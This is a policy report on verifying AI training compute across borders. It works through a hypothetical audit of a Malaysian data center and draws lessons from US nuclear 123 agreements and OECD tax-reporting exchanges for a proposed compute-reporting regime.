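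The check detects long idle periods fairly well. *The 1/W Law* (2026) projects that an idle B200 draws about 430 watts, give or take 20%, while Zand and colleagues measured 930 watts when training a large image model. If the chips had been idle for 30 of the 60 days, and the rest of each server had drawn proportionally less, the servers would have used about 5,800 megawatt-hours.

But a low total could also mean that the chips drew less power while the job was running. In a different training job, Zand and colleagues measured only 58% of rated power, apparently because the chips kept pausing between many small operations. A job like that could run for all 60 days and use less electricity than an efficient one that stopped for a month. Hourly readings would show which of the two had happened.

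Electricity use is weak evidence of whether utilization was 17% or 35%. Enskat and Wiesner (2026), in *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power*, ran almost 3,000 small training jobs on six types of chip. Power rose with utilization, but chips processing one example at a time, with utilization below 1.3%, still drew about 60% as much power as when they processed 128. On the A100, an older Nvidia chip, going from 17% to 35% would add only about 80 watts. They did not test the B200.

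### What could explain the gap

If the chips could have performed 1.6 × 10^25 operations at ordinary efficiency, the verifier has to find out what happened to the half of that capacity that is unaccounted for.

| Explanation | Does the missing compute count toward the EU total? | Record that would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The chips trained slowly throughout | There is none, and the report may be right | Tokens per second in the training log, with matrix-unit readings |
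| The chips were idle part of the time | There is none | Hourly power readings for each rack |
| Runs failed, or engineers experimented | No, if the developer discarded the results | Job schedule, with the step numbers in the training log |
| The chips trained another model | Not toward this model | Job schedule and the other model's files |
| The chips answered customers' questions | No | Request logs and traffic leaving the site |
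| The chips generated training data | Yes, unless the data are publicly accessible | Dataset records and storage logs |
| The developer underreported | Yes | The complete training log, compared with the job schedule |

Several of these can be true at once. Crashes also complicate the count, because a run that restarts from its last saved snapshot repeats some steps. The European Commission's guidelines do not list repeated steps among the compute a developer may leave out, so the developer should at least explain how it treated them.

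### The case at four levels of access

#### Public information only

*Still possible: anything up to 1.9 × 10^26 FLOP.*

Suppose the operator announced the reservation in a press release, so the chip count and dates are public but the number format used in training is not. The upper limit on training compute then assumes 4-bit numbers, because researchers are working on training with them and a B200 runs four times as fast at 4 bits as at 16. There is no lower limit, because the developer might have trained the model elsewhere.

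Based on the published size, the best single estimate is 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, but "15 trillion tokens" could describe the data the developer collected rather than the data it used. The verifier can therefore conclude that the report needs explaining, but not that it is false.

#### The developer's documents

*Still possible: 8 × 10^24 to 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP, if the contract and number format are genuine.*

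The developer supplies its contract, invoices and a configuration file that specifies 16-bit training. The upper limit on training compute assumes 60% utilization for the whole reservation. The lower limit is the developer's own figure, since the developer has no reason to exaggerate a total this close to the threshold.

Under the guidelines, developers should document their method, assumptions and uncertainties, so the verifier also asks for the calculation. It is a one-line worksheet that multiplies 6 by 120 billion parameters and 11.1 trillion tokens, with the token count labeled "training dataset". The documentation lists the servers' energy use as 7,300 megawatt-hours, close to the 8,000 expected if they ran continuously, so a month of idling is an unlikely explanation.

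She now knows where the reported figure came from, but not whether 11.1 trillion is the right number of tokens. The same company wrote both the worksheet and the paper. She can report that the arithmetic is correct but that its main input conflicts with the developer's paper.

#### The operator's records

*Still possible: 8.8 × 10^24 to 1.22 × 10^25 FLOP.*

With the developer's written consent, the operator hands over its job schedule, hourly chip readings and metered power, which also comes to 7,300 megawatt-hours.

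| Days | What the records show | Does it count? |
|---|---|---|
| 1–6 | Hundreds of small jobs | Probably not, if they were discarded experiments |
| 7–12 | Inference, with almost no traffic leaving the site | Yes, if it produced private training data |
| 13–54 | One job on all 4,000 chips, with the matrix units busy 36% of the time | Yes |
| 55–60 | Idle chips | No |

The guidelines let the verifier calculate each period separately. At full speed, the chips would perform 3.27 × 10^25 FLOP over the main job's 42 days, so 36% utilization gives 1.18 × 10^25. However, the readings include work that the Commission does not count. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and computes them again later. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations for every six that count, which reduces the utilization that counts to 27% and the total to 8.8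 × 10^24. The inference on days 7 to 12, when the chips were about 10% busy, could add 5 × 10^23.

The chips spent 18 days on other work, which is an innocent explanation for much of the gap. But the reported figure would require 24% utilization during the main job, which is lower than recomputation can explain. The verifier may conclude that 8 × 10^24 is probably too low, but she can't say that the model crossed the threshold, or even that the error exceeds 30%.

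#### A visit to the site

*Still possible: 1.13 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.*

Malaysia and both companies agree to a visit. The inspectors count 500 servers, match their serial numbers to the invoices and read the complete training log on the operator's storage system. The log ends at step 1,875,000, with 8 million tokens per step, for a total of 15 trillion tokens. Its timestamps match the job schedule. The dataset contained 11.1 trillion tokens, but the software read 3.9 trillion of them twice, and the worksheet counted each token only once.

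Storage records also show that, on days 7 to 12, an older model of the same size generated 2 trillion tokens of private training data. At two operations per parameter per token, this adds 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, for a total of 1.13 × 10^25 FLOP. The upper limit allows for the roughly 6% of operations that the simple formula leaves out.

The developer could have forged the log, but a forgery would have to match the operator's job schedule and power readings. More frequent power readings would have made forgery harder. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) found that power fluctuated during fine-tuning in a pattern consistent with chips alternating between calculation and data exchange. The operator's hourly averages cannot show that pattern because each training step in this run took about two seconds. The inspectors can instead rerun some steps from the snapshots that the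 developer kept in case of crashes.

The verifier can now conclude that the model exceeded the threshold and that its true total was about 40% higher than reported. Any fine-tuning done in Tokyo, which she has not seen, could only raise the total. Her evidence does not prove that the developer meant to deceive. Counting repeated data only once could have been a mistake, though a careless one, since the company had published the correct number.

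### How the legal route changes with the parties

The arithmetic stays the same in the following variations, but the verifier's access to the records does not.

If the developer were Chinese, the operator would need an American license to continue such a rental. National Law Review lists the B200 at 36,000 TPP, so the cluster's 4,000 chips total 144,000,000 TPP, twelve times the US license threshold. If BIS treated the finished rental as a past violation, a criminal investigation might obtain detailed logs through the American parent, but the AI Office could not.

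China's blocking rule would cover only copies of the logs stored in China, but the operator would be less willing to volunteer records that could be used against it in an export case. The Malaysian government could not yet supply the missing information. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the trade ministry did not have details from operators about their customers based in China.

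If the developer is American, the remote-access rule does not apply, so no license application describes the rental. The state AI laws do not apply to the run because the cluster could not have reached 10^26 operations in 60 days, even at full 16-bit speed. An American court could order the developer to produce its files, but no American authority has an obvious reason to ask for them. The AI Office would rely on the developer's European sales and assets, which may well be larger than the Tokyo company's.

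If the operator is a local company with no foreign parent, the verifier can't get its records through the United States. The verifier then needs the developer's consent, and the chip supplier can confirm only what it delivered. The verifier could ask the Malaysian government for help, but the government has little information so far. The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs* quotes the trade minister telling Parliament on December 1, "We do not even know who is importing these chips."

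Malaysia's planned disclosure law will not help soon, since the government does not expect to present its data center bill until 2027. The verifier should ask for metered megawatt-hours instead of relying on electricity bills. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that operators will have to pay for capacity they reserve but do not use. An electricity bill could therefore suggest that idle chips were working.

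### Signs that an audit was not done properly

- The finding is a single number, with no range and no list of assumptions.
- The auditor assumed a utilization rate, and a different reasonable rate would reverse the finding. In the invented case, the result changes at 21%.
- Every record came from the developer, or from an operator in the same corporate group.
- The auditor did not establish the number format and server type before choosing the chips' peak speed.
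- The calculation uses Nvidia's "GPU utilization" reading as if it were the share of peak speed.
- The token count is the size of the dataset, and nobody checked for repeated passes.
- The electricity estimate uses rated power, or compares the servers' consumption with a meter that also covers cooling.
- The chip-hours do not add up. Here, 4,000 chips for 60 days should come to 5.76 million, including idle time.
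- The audit covers the main training job but not fine-tuning or synthetic data, which may have been produced in another country.
- The auditor asked for telemetry months after the run and never sent a request to preserve it.
- The report mentions "legal obstacles" without naming the law, or treats an operator's refusal as proof against the developer.
- The auditor found the records "consistent with" the reported figure and therefore called it verified, without asking which other totals they would also fit.

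## Nuclear supply agreements as a model

In the hypothetical audit, the verifier could determine the total compute only because Malaysia and both companies agreed to a visit after the run. Nuclear suppliers negotiate such access before they ship anything. Under section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act, American companies can export reactors and reactor fuel only to countries that have signed a cooperation agreement with the United States. This "123 agreement" gives the US government lasting rights over the goods. *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* (Kerr and Nikitin, 2026), a primer for Congress, lists agreements with Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and the United Arab Emirates, but none with Malaysia.

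### What the supplier keeps

The agreement with the Emirates took effect in December 2009 and runs for thirty years. Its text, in the White House's *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States* (2009), gives the United States five main rights:

- *Safeguards.* The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, must be able to check all nuclear activities in the Emirates, including those that involve no American supplies.
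- *Consent.* A consent right is a supplier country's right to approve or refuse later uses or transfers of what it exported. The Emirates need American consent to send the goods to another country, to enrich American-supplied uranium, or to reprocess spent fuel, which separates out plutonium.
- *Physical protection.* The Emirates must guard the material to an international standard, and either government can ask for a review.
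- *Return.* After a serious violation, the United States can stop cooperating and demand the goods back, along with any plutonium made with them. It must pay their market value, and it should normally give the Emirates a chance to correct a violation that was not deliberate.
- *Inspection if the IAEA stops.* American inspectors may then review designs, demand records, install measuring devices and visit every place they need to see to account for the material. The Emirates may reject individual inspectors, but not unreasonably.

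Most of these controls outlast the agreement and apply for as long as the goods remain in the Emirates and are still usable.

The Emirates also promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, a promise the Atomic Energy Act does not require. In return, the United States agreed to help them get a reliable supply of fuel and to offer them terms no worse than it gives any other Middle Eastern country without nuclear weapons.

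### How governments keep track of the material

A shipment comes under the agreement once the receiving government confirms this to the supplier. The obligations then follow the material and extend to whatever the buyer makes from it. If an American reactor produces plutonium, American consent rights cover all of it. If only some of the fuel is American and the reactor is not, they cover a share:

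covered plutonium = plutonium produced × American material used ÷ all material used

If a quarter of the fuel is American and the reactor produces 200 kilograms of plutonium, American consent rights cover 50 kilograms of it, and the same rule applies to anything made from that share. The governments treat equal quantities of equivalent material as interchangeable, so nobody has to trace individual atoms.

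Each government must also run a national accounting system. Operators record what arrives and leaves, and take stock periodically:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

IAEA inspectors check records of nuclear material by counting fuel assemblies and by weighing and sampling material. They use seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. Under the Emirati agreement, either government can ask the other for a report on all the material the agreement covers, and the United States can ask the Emirates to let the IAEA share information about its safeguards work. The United States also exchanges reports on covered material every year with several other partners.

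These rights produce good records only if somebody uses them. In 1993, American agencies could confirm the location of just 1,160 of the roughly 17,500 kilograms of American highly enriched uranium still abroad, according to a 2011 report by the Government Accountability Office.

### The Saudi agreement

The newest 123 agreement, which the United States and Saudi Arabia signed in July 2026, is weaker. The Trump administration sent it to Congress on August 24. WPXI's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote*, an Associated Press report of December 3, says it will take effect after December 14 unless both chambers vote to block it. Trump could veto such a measure. According to The Straits Times' *US senators expect vote soon on bid to block Saudi nuclear pact*, opponents are unlikely to win majorities in both chambers. AGSI's *Congress and the U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026)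 expects the agreement to enter into force but notes that the next Congress, which Democrats will control, could obstruct it. Trump has insisted that Saudi Arabia first join the Abraham Accords and recognize Israel, though the agreement does not mention this condition.

The Arms Control Association (2026), which opposes the agreement, found that the documents sent to Congress do not require Saudi Arabia to adopt the Additional Protocol, a set of wider inspection rights that 144 countries have ratified. The IAEA would get extra access only at "covered sites", where the two countries cooperate. It would have to give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if inspectors were already at the site. Saudi Arabia could be allowed to enrich uranium to 5% after a two-year joint study, and to as much as 20% after a second study. Two side letters are classified. WPXI reports that the IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi,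 considers the inspection terms satisfactory.

Inspections of covered sites can show whether supplied material has gone missing, but they are a poor way to find undeclared sites. An agreement about American chips would have the same gap. Malaysia could fully comply while a developer there trained a model on Huawei chips, so the agreement would have to cover every large cluster, whoever made its chips.

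The Saudi agreement could also weaken the Emirati one. If the United States lets Saudi Arabia enrich uranium, the Emirates can point to the promise of equal terms and ask for the same.

### When the rights changed behavior

South Korea arranged to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s but gave it up in 1976 after the United States threatened to withhold support for its reactor program. In 1988, Taiwan shut down a research reactor that could have supplied plutonium for a weapon, also under American pressure. Both governments depended on the United States for their defense as well, so it is hard to tell how much the threat to withhold nuclear support achieved on its own.

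Congress approved China's first agreement in 1985 but barred export licenses until the president certified that China would use the goods peacefully and reported on its nonproliferation policies. President Clinton did so in January 1998, a few months after China promised to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran. The condition seems to have helped, but it took more than twelve years, and Congress had suspended cooperation for part of that time because of the Tiananmen crackdown.

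From 1978, the US government approved shipments of Japanese spent fuel to Europe for reprocessing one at a time. In 1988 it gave advance consent for thirty years, as Kerr and Nikitin describe. This saved both governments a good deal of work, but the United States no longer decided each case as it arose.

### When they failed or the United States waived them

India's first nuclear test, in May 1974, used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, which ran with American heavy water. India had promised to use both only for peaceful purposes. It called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion", and the contracts had not clearly ruled out such explosions. A chip agreement could fail in the same way if it required operators to report "training" without specifying whether that included fine-tuning and generating synthetic data.

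Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, but the United States kept supplying fuel to two American-built reactors at Tarapur, north of Mumbai. In 1978 Congress made comprehensive IAEA safeguards a condition of such exports, and India refused to accept them. When the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission declined to license more fuel in 1980, President Carter authorized it himself, and the Senate let the shipment through by 48 votes to 46. Two years later, the two governments agreed that France would supply the fuel instead. India continued to accept safeguards at Tarapur, but it disputed the American claim to a say in whether the spent fuel could be reprocessed.

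In 2006 Congress exempted India from some of the usual requirements, and a 123 agreement took effect in December 2008. It lets India reprocess American-supplied fuel, but only in a new plant under IAEA safeguards. A 2010 arrangement lets American officials inspect the security of two such plants. The United States kept some access, but it dropped its demand for safeguards on all of India's nuclear facilities and gained little commercially. According to the Arms Control Association, no American company has sold India a reactor since.

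The law requires the United States to end nuclear exports to a country without nuclear weapons if it tests one, but the president can waive this requirement if ending them would seriously harm American nonproliferation goals or security. Much also depends on who is in office. South Korea's 2015 agreement, for example, allows it to enrich uranium if a joint commission approves, but the United States opposed enrichment there until Trump reversed that position in November 2025.

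In these cases, the threat to cut off supply worked when the buyer badly needed the supplier. It failed when the buyer had another supplier or the United States valued the relationship more than enforcing the agreement. Chip agreements should follow the same pattern. The threat would probably work best with small host countries and worst with countries the United States wants as allies.

### The same rights for chips

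No published proposal appears to apply the full set of rights in a 123 agreement to chips. The closest is the "Secure Chips Agreement" in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. This resembles the rule that a buyer must accept IAEA safeguards, but it concerns a country's laws more than the records of a particular cluster.

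Proposals for the Gulf are narrower. The New Lines Institute (2026) recommends a "multitier chip security regulation framework" for data centers in the Emirates, mainly to stop anyone from diverting the chips. CSET's *U.S. AI Statecraft* points to the former program of preapproved data center operators. The Institute for Progress suggests offering hosts local data centers and confidential computing to ease their concerns about sovereignty. Confidential computing could also make hosts more willing to accept a visit, though it would make the telemetry somewhat less useful.

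The following table translates each nuclear right for the Johor data center.

| Nuclear right | Version for chips | What the verifier gains |
|---|---|---|
| Accounting for material | An inventory by serial number, updated when chips arrive, move or go to scrap | The number and type of chips |
| Consent to transfer or new use | Approval for resale, relocation or a new class of customer | Notice before a large run begins |
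| Inventory reports | An annual statement of chip-hours and electricity for each large customer | A total to compare with the invoices |
| Physical protection | Security standards for the chips and the stored logs | Logs that are harder to alter |
| Inspection | A right to visit at short notice, accompanied by host officials | Job schedules and meter readings at the source |
| Return of the goods | Loss of new chips, spare parts and software updates | An operator with a reason to comply |

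The American remote-access rule of November 2026 already requires consent for some new customers. The rest would need an agreement with Malaysia.

#### The annual compute statement

Chip-hours could be balanced much like nuclear material:

unexplained chip-hours = chips × hours in the year − hours rented − hours idle or under repair

The 10,000 H100s in Johor have 87.6 million chip-hours available in a year. The Singapore developer reported a run of thirty days, or 7.2 million chip-hours. If the run had actually lasted sixty days and the operator's statement listed only the first thirty, another 7.2 million chip-hours, about 8% of the year's total, would be unexplained. The operator could report those hours as idle, but if the chips had been idle, the electricity figure should be lower.

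Small gaps would matter too. At 40% utilization, the cluster would need less than six days, or about 1.6% of its yearly chip-hours, to perform the 2 × 10^24 operations that separate the developer's report from the EU threshold. A statement that left 5% of chip-hours unexplained could therefore reveal a month of hidden use, but it could not show whether a developer this close to the threshold had crossed it.

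An annual statement might also arrive long after the operator had deleted its detailed telemetry. The consent right could make up for this if approval of a large new customer automatically required the operator to keep that customer's job schedules and power readings for, say, two years.

#### How Brussels could take part

The United States would hold these rights, so the AI Office would still depend on the US government to share what it learned. But the Emirati agreement allows for a second "safeguarding state". If IAEA safeguards lapse, another government that both sides accept can inspect alongside the Americans and see the same information. The agreement also lets the two governments agree that another supplier will exercise certain consent rights. A chip agreement between the United States and Malaysia could use similar clauses to give the EU access.

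The clause on equal terms could also help, because Malaysia would have less reason to fear losing tenants if the United States promised not to offer Malaysia's neighbors easier conditions. But the Saudi agreement shows how such a promise can later lower standards.

### Where chips differ from uranium

An inspector can sample plutonium years after a reactor made it, but a finished training run leaves only records and a model, and an inspector can't tell from the model's weights how much compute went into it. Nuclear accounting isn't exact either. Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho was designed to separate about 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year, so a measurement error of 1% would be 80 kilograms, ten times the amount that the IAEA considers enough for a bomb. Inspectors compensate with seals, cameras and continuous monitoring. Power meters and protected logs could serve a similar purpose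 in a data center, but only if they are in place before the run starts.

The proportional rule does not translate well to AI models. Suppose a developer performs 70% of its training on American chips and the rest on Huawei's. American consent rights could hardly apply to 70% of the model, because a model, unlike plutonium, cannot be divided. If they applied to the whole model and to every smaller model distilled from it, the United States would be claiming a say over much of the world's software. Verification doesn't require such a broad claim, because the reporting duty can attach to the chip-hours alone.

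Chips also age much faster than reactors. A thirty-year agreement would outlast several generations of them, so the two governments would need to update its definitions regularly and release old chips from the inventory. Short lifetimes give the supplier some leverage, because an operator that wants to stay competitive has to keep buying. But cutting off future supplies would not stop a sixty-day training run that had already begun, and a cluster can keep working for a long time with old software. Taking the chips back would be even slower, and the United States would have to pay for them if it followed the nuclear precedent.

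A reactor normally has one operator, but a data center may serve hundreds of customers, so a visiting inspector could easily see the records of companies unconnected to the training run. The agreement could reduce this problem by covering only reservations above a set size and letting the operator report all other use as a single total. Uranium accounting is a less useful model here because equal batches of uranium are interchangeable. The agreement must prevent an operator from substituting one customer's chip-hours for another's, which would hide the training run without changing the total.

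Competition between suppliers limits how much any of them can demand. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defends the Saudi agreement partly by arguing that it keeps China and Russia from building the kingdom's nuclear program, and Saudi Arabia has sought reactor bids from companies in both countries. The Arms Control Association replies that neither country has supplied Saudi Arabia with enrichment technology. Both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, 48 exporting countries whose nonbinding guidelines normally call for the Additional Protocol before such a sale. Rubio's argument is stronger for reactors than for enrichment plants, which few countries are willing to sell.

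The United States is in a stronger position with chips for now, but buyers may switch suppliers when they have a choice, as India did when it turned to French fuel. The United States would be wise to agree on common conditions with other countries in the supply chain, such as Taiwan, Japan and the Netherlands, while it still has this advantage.

There is also no international agency like the IAEA to inspect computing, and creating one would take years. In the 1950s, the United States exported nuclear technology without waiting for international inspectors. It sent its own inspectors under bilateral agreements, and the IAEA took over much of that work in the 1960s. Chip inspections could begin the same way, with a small joint team from the United States, Malaysia and perhaps the EU. Other governments would have less reason to trust this team's findings than those of an international body,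 especially if it cleared an American developer.

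## Tax reporting and automatic exchange as a model

Tax authorities also have to check what companies and people do abroad without an international inspectorate. Governments have agreed on standard forms, which each one collects at home and sends to the others every year. A similar exchange for compute would be cheaper than nuclear-style inspections because inspectors would not have to visit foreign data centers. Its weakness is that officials would see only what filers reported.

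### One table for each multinational

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) designed one such form to expose multinationals that shift profits to low-tax countries on paper. The OECD's *Transfer Pricing Documentation and Country-by-Country Reporting, Action 13* (2015) is part of a larger project on "base erosion and profit shifting" (BEPS) and includes model laws and model agreements between governments.

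Country-by-country reporting applies to multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. The parent company files one table with its own country's tax authority, with a row for each country where the group operates. The columns give revenue, profit, tax, capital, accumulated earnings, employees and tangible assets. For example, an official who sees €400 million of profit and six employees in Bermuda has reason to ask about the group's business there. The parent's tax authority then sends the report to the other countries where the group has companies.

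The OECD's *Progress continues in strengthening tax transparency through country-by-country reporting* (2025) reports that by April 2025, more than 120 jurisdictions had passed filing laws and pairs of them had set up over 4,900 exchange relationships. EY's *OECD releases outcomes of eighth peer review on BEPS Action 13* (2025) counts 101 jurisdictions with exchange agreements, so around twenty collect reports but have not agreed to share them.

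### When the parent's country does not share

In this situation, the OECD's *Guidance on the Implementation of Country-by-Country Reporting* (2024) lets the group name another of its companies as a surrogate parent, which files the whole report in its own country. A parent may also file voluntarily at home before the law there requires it, which RegFollower describes as a form of surrogate filing. Other countries then can't demand the report from the group's local companies, as long as the parent files on time, its country has passed a reporting law by the deadline, and an exchange agreement is in force.

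If nobody shares the report, a country may require a local subsidiary to file it. The OECD accepts such local filing in three situations:

- The parent has no duty to file at home.
- The two countries have a tax agreement, but no agreement to exchange these reports took effect before the filing deadline.
- The parent's country has a "systemic failure", meaning that it stopped sending reports without a valid reason or persistently fails to send them.

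A country that has no tax agreement with the parent company's country may fall outside all three and receive no reports. A flow chart by the Tax Justice Network (2020) shows that even two countries that have joined the multilateral agreement on these reports must also select each other as partners before they exchange any.

Local filing would work for some compute reports. If Singapore did not share a developer's report, the EU could require the developer's authorized representative in Europe to file it. Local filing would not work for the Malaysian operator in Johor, which has no European subsidiary that the EU could require to file.

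### Bank accounts: a third party reports

Multinationals fill in their own country-by-country reports, but governments get information about bank accounts from the banks, which have less reason to lie than the taxpayer. The United States began this in 2010 with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA), which requires foreign banks to report their American customers' accounts to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). If a bank refuses, American payers must withhold 30% of certain payments to it. Nearly all financial institutions chose to report. Payers still withheld more than $4 billion for the tax years 2014 to 2022, according to *The IRS Has Not Successfully Addressed the Highest Balance Foreign Account Tax* (2026), a report by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA).

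The OECD's Common Reporting Standard followed in 2014. Banks identify customers who live abroad and report their balances, interest, dividends and sale proceeds to the local tax authority, which forwards the data once a year to the customer's home country. Before the standard, an authority usually had to ask about a particular taxpayer and needed grounds for suspicion. *From Tax Secrecy to Tax Transparency* (Parrinello, 2026) counts 125 participating tax administrations in 2025. *Assessing the coverage of the automatic exchange of information under the CRS* (Boas, Collin and colleagues, 2025) cites OECD figures showing that the exchange for 2022 covered over 123 million accounts holding almost €12 trillion.

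The United States, the world's largest financial center, has not joined the Common Reporting Standard. It collects data on Americans through FATCA but does not send other governments the full reports they send each other.

### What the reports changed

Economists can measure the effect of country-by-country reports because only companies above a fixed revenue must file them. Hugger (2019) compared companies that had to report with companies that did not, before and after the rule took effect. The reporting companies' effective tax rates (tax as a share of profit) rose by about one percentage point, but their total tax payments did not rise, possibly because they did less business.

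Tuinsma, De Witte and colleagues (2023) compared European groups just above and just below the €750 million revenue threshold for reporting and found an increase of six points. Their method assumes that the two sets of groups are otherwise alike. But Hugger found unusually many companies just below the threshold, which suggests that some had kept their revenue down to avoid reporting. The smaller estimate therefore seems safer. Developers could similarly keep their training compute just below a threshold to avoid reporting.

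Reporting also affected where companies put their operations. De Simone and Olbert (2021), in *Real Effects of Private Country-by-Country Disclosure*, found that companies required to report increased their staff and physical assets, mainly in European countries with preferential tax regimes. Profits booked in such a country look more plausible if the company has staff there. Garcia-Bernardo and Janský (2021) used the new reports to estimate that multinationals shifted more than $850 billion in profits in 2017.

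Studies of the Common Reporting Standard find that deposits in tax havens fell by between 12% and 35%, though some of that money may have moved elsewhere. Casi, Spengel and Stage (2018), in *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard*, compared deposits in havens with deposits in other countries from late 2014 to September 2017. After the havens passed laws implementing the standard, their deposits fell by 11.9% relative to other countries, or about $46 billion. Around the time the standard took effect, deposits in the United States rose by 10.9%, or about $60 billion. The timing is consistent with money moving from the havens to the United States, but the data don't trace individual owners, so they can't prove it.

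The best evidence comes from Denmark. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2026) matches about 650,000 foreign bank reports a year with tax returns and cross-border transfers, and estimates that automatic exchange reduced the offshore tax gap by about 70%. Owners brought home around 40% of the wealth that would otherwise have stayed hidden and began to declare another 20%. About another 10% remained undeclared, but the tax authority could now find it through audits.

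Boas and his Danish colleagues also checked people who had moved money to or from their own accounts abroad. In close to 30% of these cases, no foreign bank had sent a report. They point out that a bank's own government loses no tax revenue if the bank fails to report, so the government has little incentive to check.

The effect of automatic exchange depends heavily on enforcement in both the sending and receiving countries. *Lost in Information* (Alstadsæter, Casi and colleagues, 2023) studied transfers to Norway from accounts in 41 tax havens. Transfers from accounts with owners in another haven rose by up to 73% where the haven enforced the standard well, but did not change where enforcement was weak. Deposits in havens also fell nearly twice as much when the receiving country had a highly digitized tax administration. The Oxford University Centre for Business Taxation's *The Compliance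 Effects of Automatic Information Exchange* warns that the Danish results may not extend to countries with less capacity to process the reports.

### How much authorities use what they receive

An authority first has to match each report to a taxpayer. Parrinello gives matching rates of 82% to 96% for accounts that people hold directly. In Denmark and Britain, authorities could find the true owners of only 60% of reportable passive companies, which mainly hold investments. Boas and colleagues, who studied 16 countries, attribute part of the problem to the lack of an internationally valid company number. They also found that Norway made little use of the data before 2022 because reports arrived late or did not clearly identify the owner.

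The American record is worse. The IRS identified 405 people with large foreign accounts who appeared to have broken their own FATCA reporting duty, and examined 12 of them. Five of those examinations led to $39.7 million in additional tax, so further examinations might well have been worthwhile. Officials cited limited resources, although the agency had by then spent nearly $683 million on FATCA.

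The figures also needed checking. The 405 people supposedly held $6.2 trillion, and three of them held nearly $6 trillion of it. *The Offshore World According to FATCA* (Johannesen, Reck and colleagues, 2024) puts the foreign accounts of all US taxpayers at around $4 trillion, so somebody had probably entered a few balances wrongly. A compute return with three extra zeros in the chip-hours would be easier to notice, because no country has enough chips to supply that much compute.

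### A draft compute return

A compute exchange could combine the two tax models. The developer's parent company would file a table by country, and each data center operator would separately report its large customers.

Revenue would be a poor threshold for developers because a small company can train a reportable model. The reporting duty could instead start when a group uses 2.5 million H100-hours in a year, with faster chips counted in proportion. At full 16-bit speed, this gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU threshold. A developer could still exceed the EU threshold without reaching the chip-hour limit by training at 8-bit precision or spreading the run over two years, so authorities would need the power to request a return from smaller users.

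A hypothetical developer in Toronto sells a model in Europe and files this return for 2026. All the chips are H100s, and chip-hours include idle time.

| Country | Chips owned | Chips rented | Chip-hours (millions) | Largest run (FLOP) | Operator | Server energy (MWh) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | 1,000 | 0 | 8.76 | 3 × 10^23 | The developer | 6,100 |
| Malaysia | 0 | 4,000 | 5.76 | 7.5 × 10^24 | A Malaysian company | 5,600 |

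The Malaysian row lists sixty days of pre-training at 36% utilization, and the largest run in Canada was fine-tuning. The two runs total 7.8 × 10^24 FLOP, so the developer says its model is below the EU threshold. The energy figures are plausible, at a little under one kilowatt-hour per chip-hour for training and less for chips that mostly serve users.

An operator near Oslo files its own return in Norway:

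| Item | Operator's entry |
|---|---|
| Customer | A company in Ireland |
| Customer's ultimate parent | The Toronto developer |
| Chips and dates | 1,500 H100s, September 1 to October 30 |
| Chip-hours | 2.16 million |
| Server energy | 1,900 MWh |

Norway sends this entry to Canada, where an official looks for a Norwegian row in the developer's return and finds none. The missing chip-hours are enough to matter:

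2.16 million × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 × 0.35 ≈ 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP at 35% utilization

7.8 × 10^24 + 2.7 × 10^24 = 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP

If the developer used the Norwegian chips to train the same model, the model probably crossed the EU threshold. If it used them to answer customers' questions, the model's training compute total does not change, but the return was still incomplete. Canada can now ask the developer for an explanation and ask Norway to make the operator keep its job schedules. The AI Office would receive both returns because the model is on sale in Europe.

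The returns can be matched only if the operator has identified who is behind the Irish company, so both should carry a common company number, such as the legal entity identifier that many financial firms already use. Parrinello notes that at one bank in the Isle of Man, other institutions had to report 81% of the wealth belonging to residents of participating countries, and some such institutions belong to the clients they report on. A developer could likewise set up a reseller to control what is reported about it. The company that runs the data center should therefore remain responsible for reporting the final user, even if it rents out the chips through a reseller.

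Matching works for chip-hours but not for operations, so it would not settle the dispute over utilization in the original Johor case. The Canadian row has no second reporter because the developer runs that site itself, though the site's electricity supplier could at least confirm the energy figure.

### What an exchange would need

Compute reporting needs a common definition of what to count. The OECD issued its first guidance on country-by-country tax reports in 2016 and was still adding to it in May 2024, including on whether profit includes certain dividends from companies in the same group. Chip-hours are easier to define than profit, but a training run is no easier, so the compute return should specify which stages of training and which discarded work to count.

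The tax reporting schedule would be too slow for compute. A parent company has a year after its financial year ends to file a country-by-country report, and other countries typically receive it about three months later. On that schedule, the AI Office would learn in March 2028 about a run from January 2026, long after the operator had deleted its detailed logs. Compute returns would have to be quarterly, and operators would have to keep the logs until the authorities had compared the two sides.

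Tax authorities may use country-by-country reports to assess risk and compile statistics, but not to calculate a tax bill by formula. Tax Research UK's *The OECD attaches almost impossible conditions to country-by-country reporting* (2015) quotes the rule that a country which does so must promptly concede the resulting adjustment. A country can suspend exchange with a partner that breaks the rules on confidentiality or use, after consulting it. Under similar terms, a mismatch in the Toronto returns could justify a request for logs but not a fine. That seems right, because the missing chip-hours could have many innocent uses.

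In 2025, the OECD peer-reviewed 142 jurisdictions on their laws, their exchange arrangements, and their confidentiality and use of the data, according to IBFD's *OECD Reports Record Progress in Global Country-by-Country Reporting Compliance for 2025* (2025). A country could do well on all three while its companies filed false figures. Reviews of bank reporting examine practice more closely, and one found 36% of 101 jurisdictions at least partly noncompliant. For compute, reviewers should compare a sample of operators' returns with metered electricity use.

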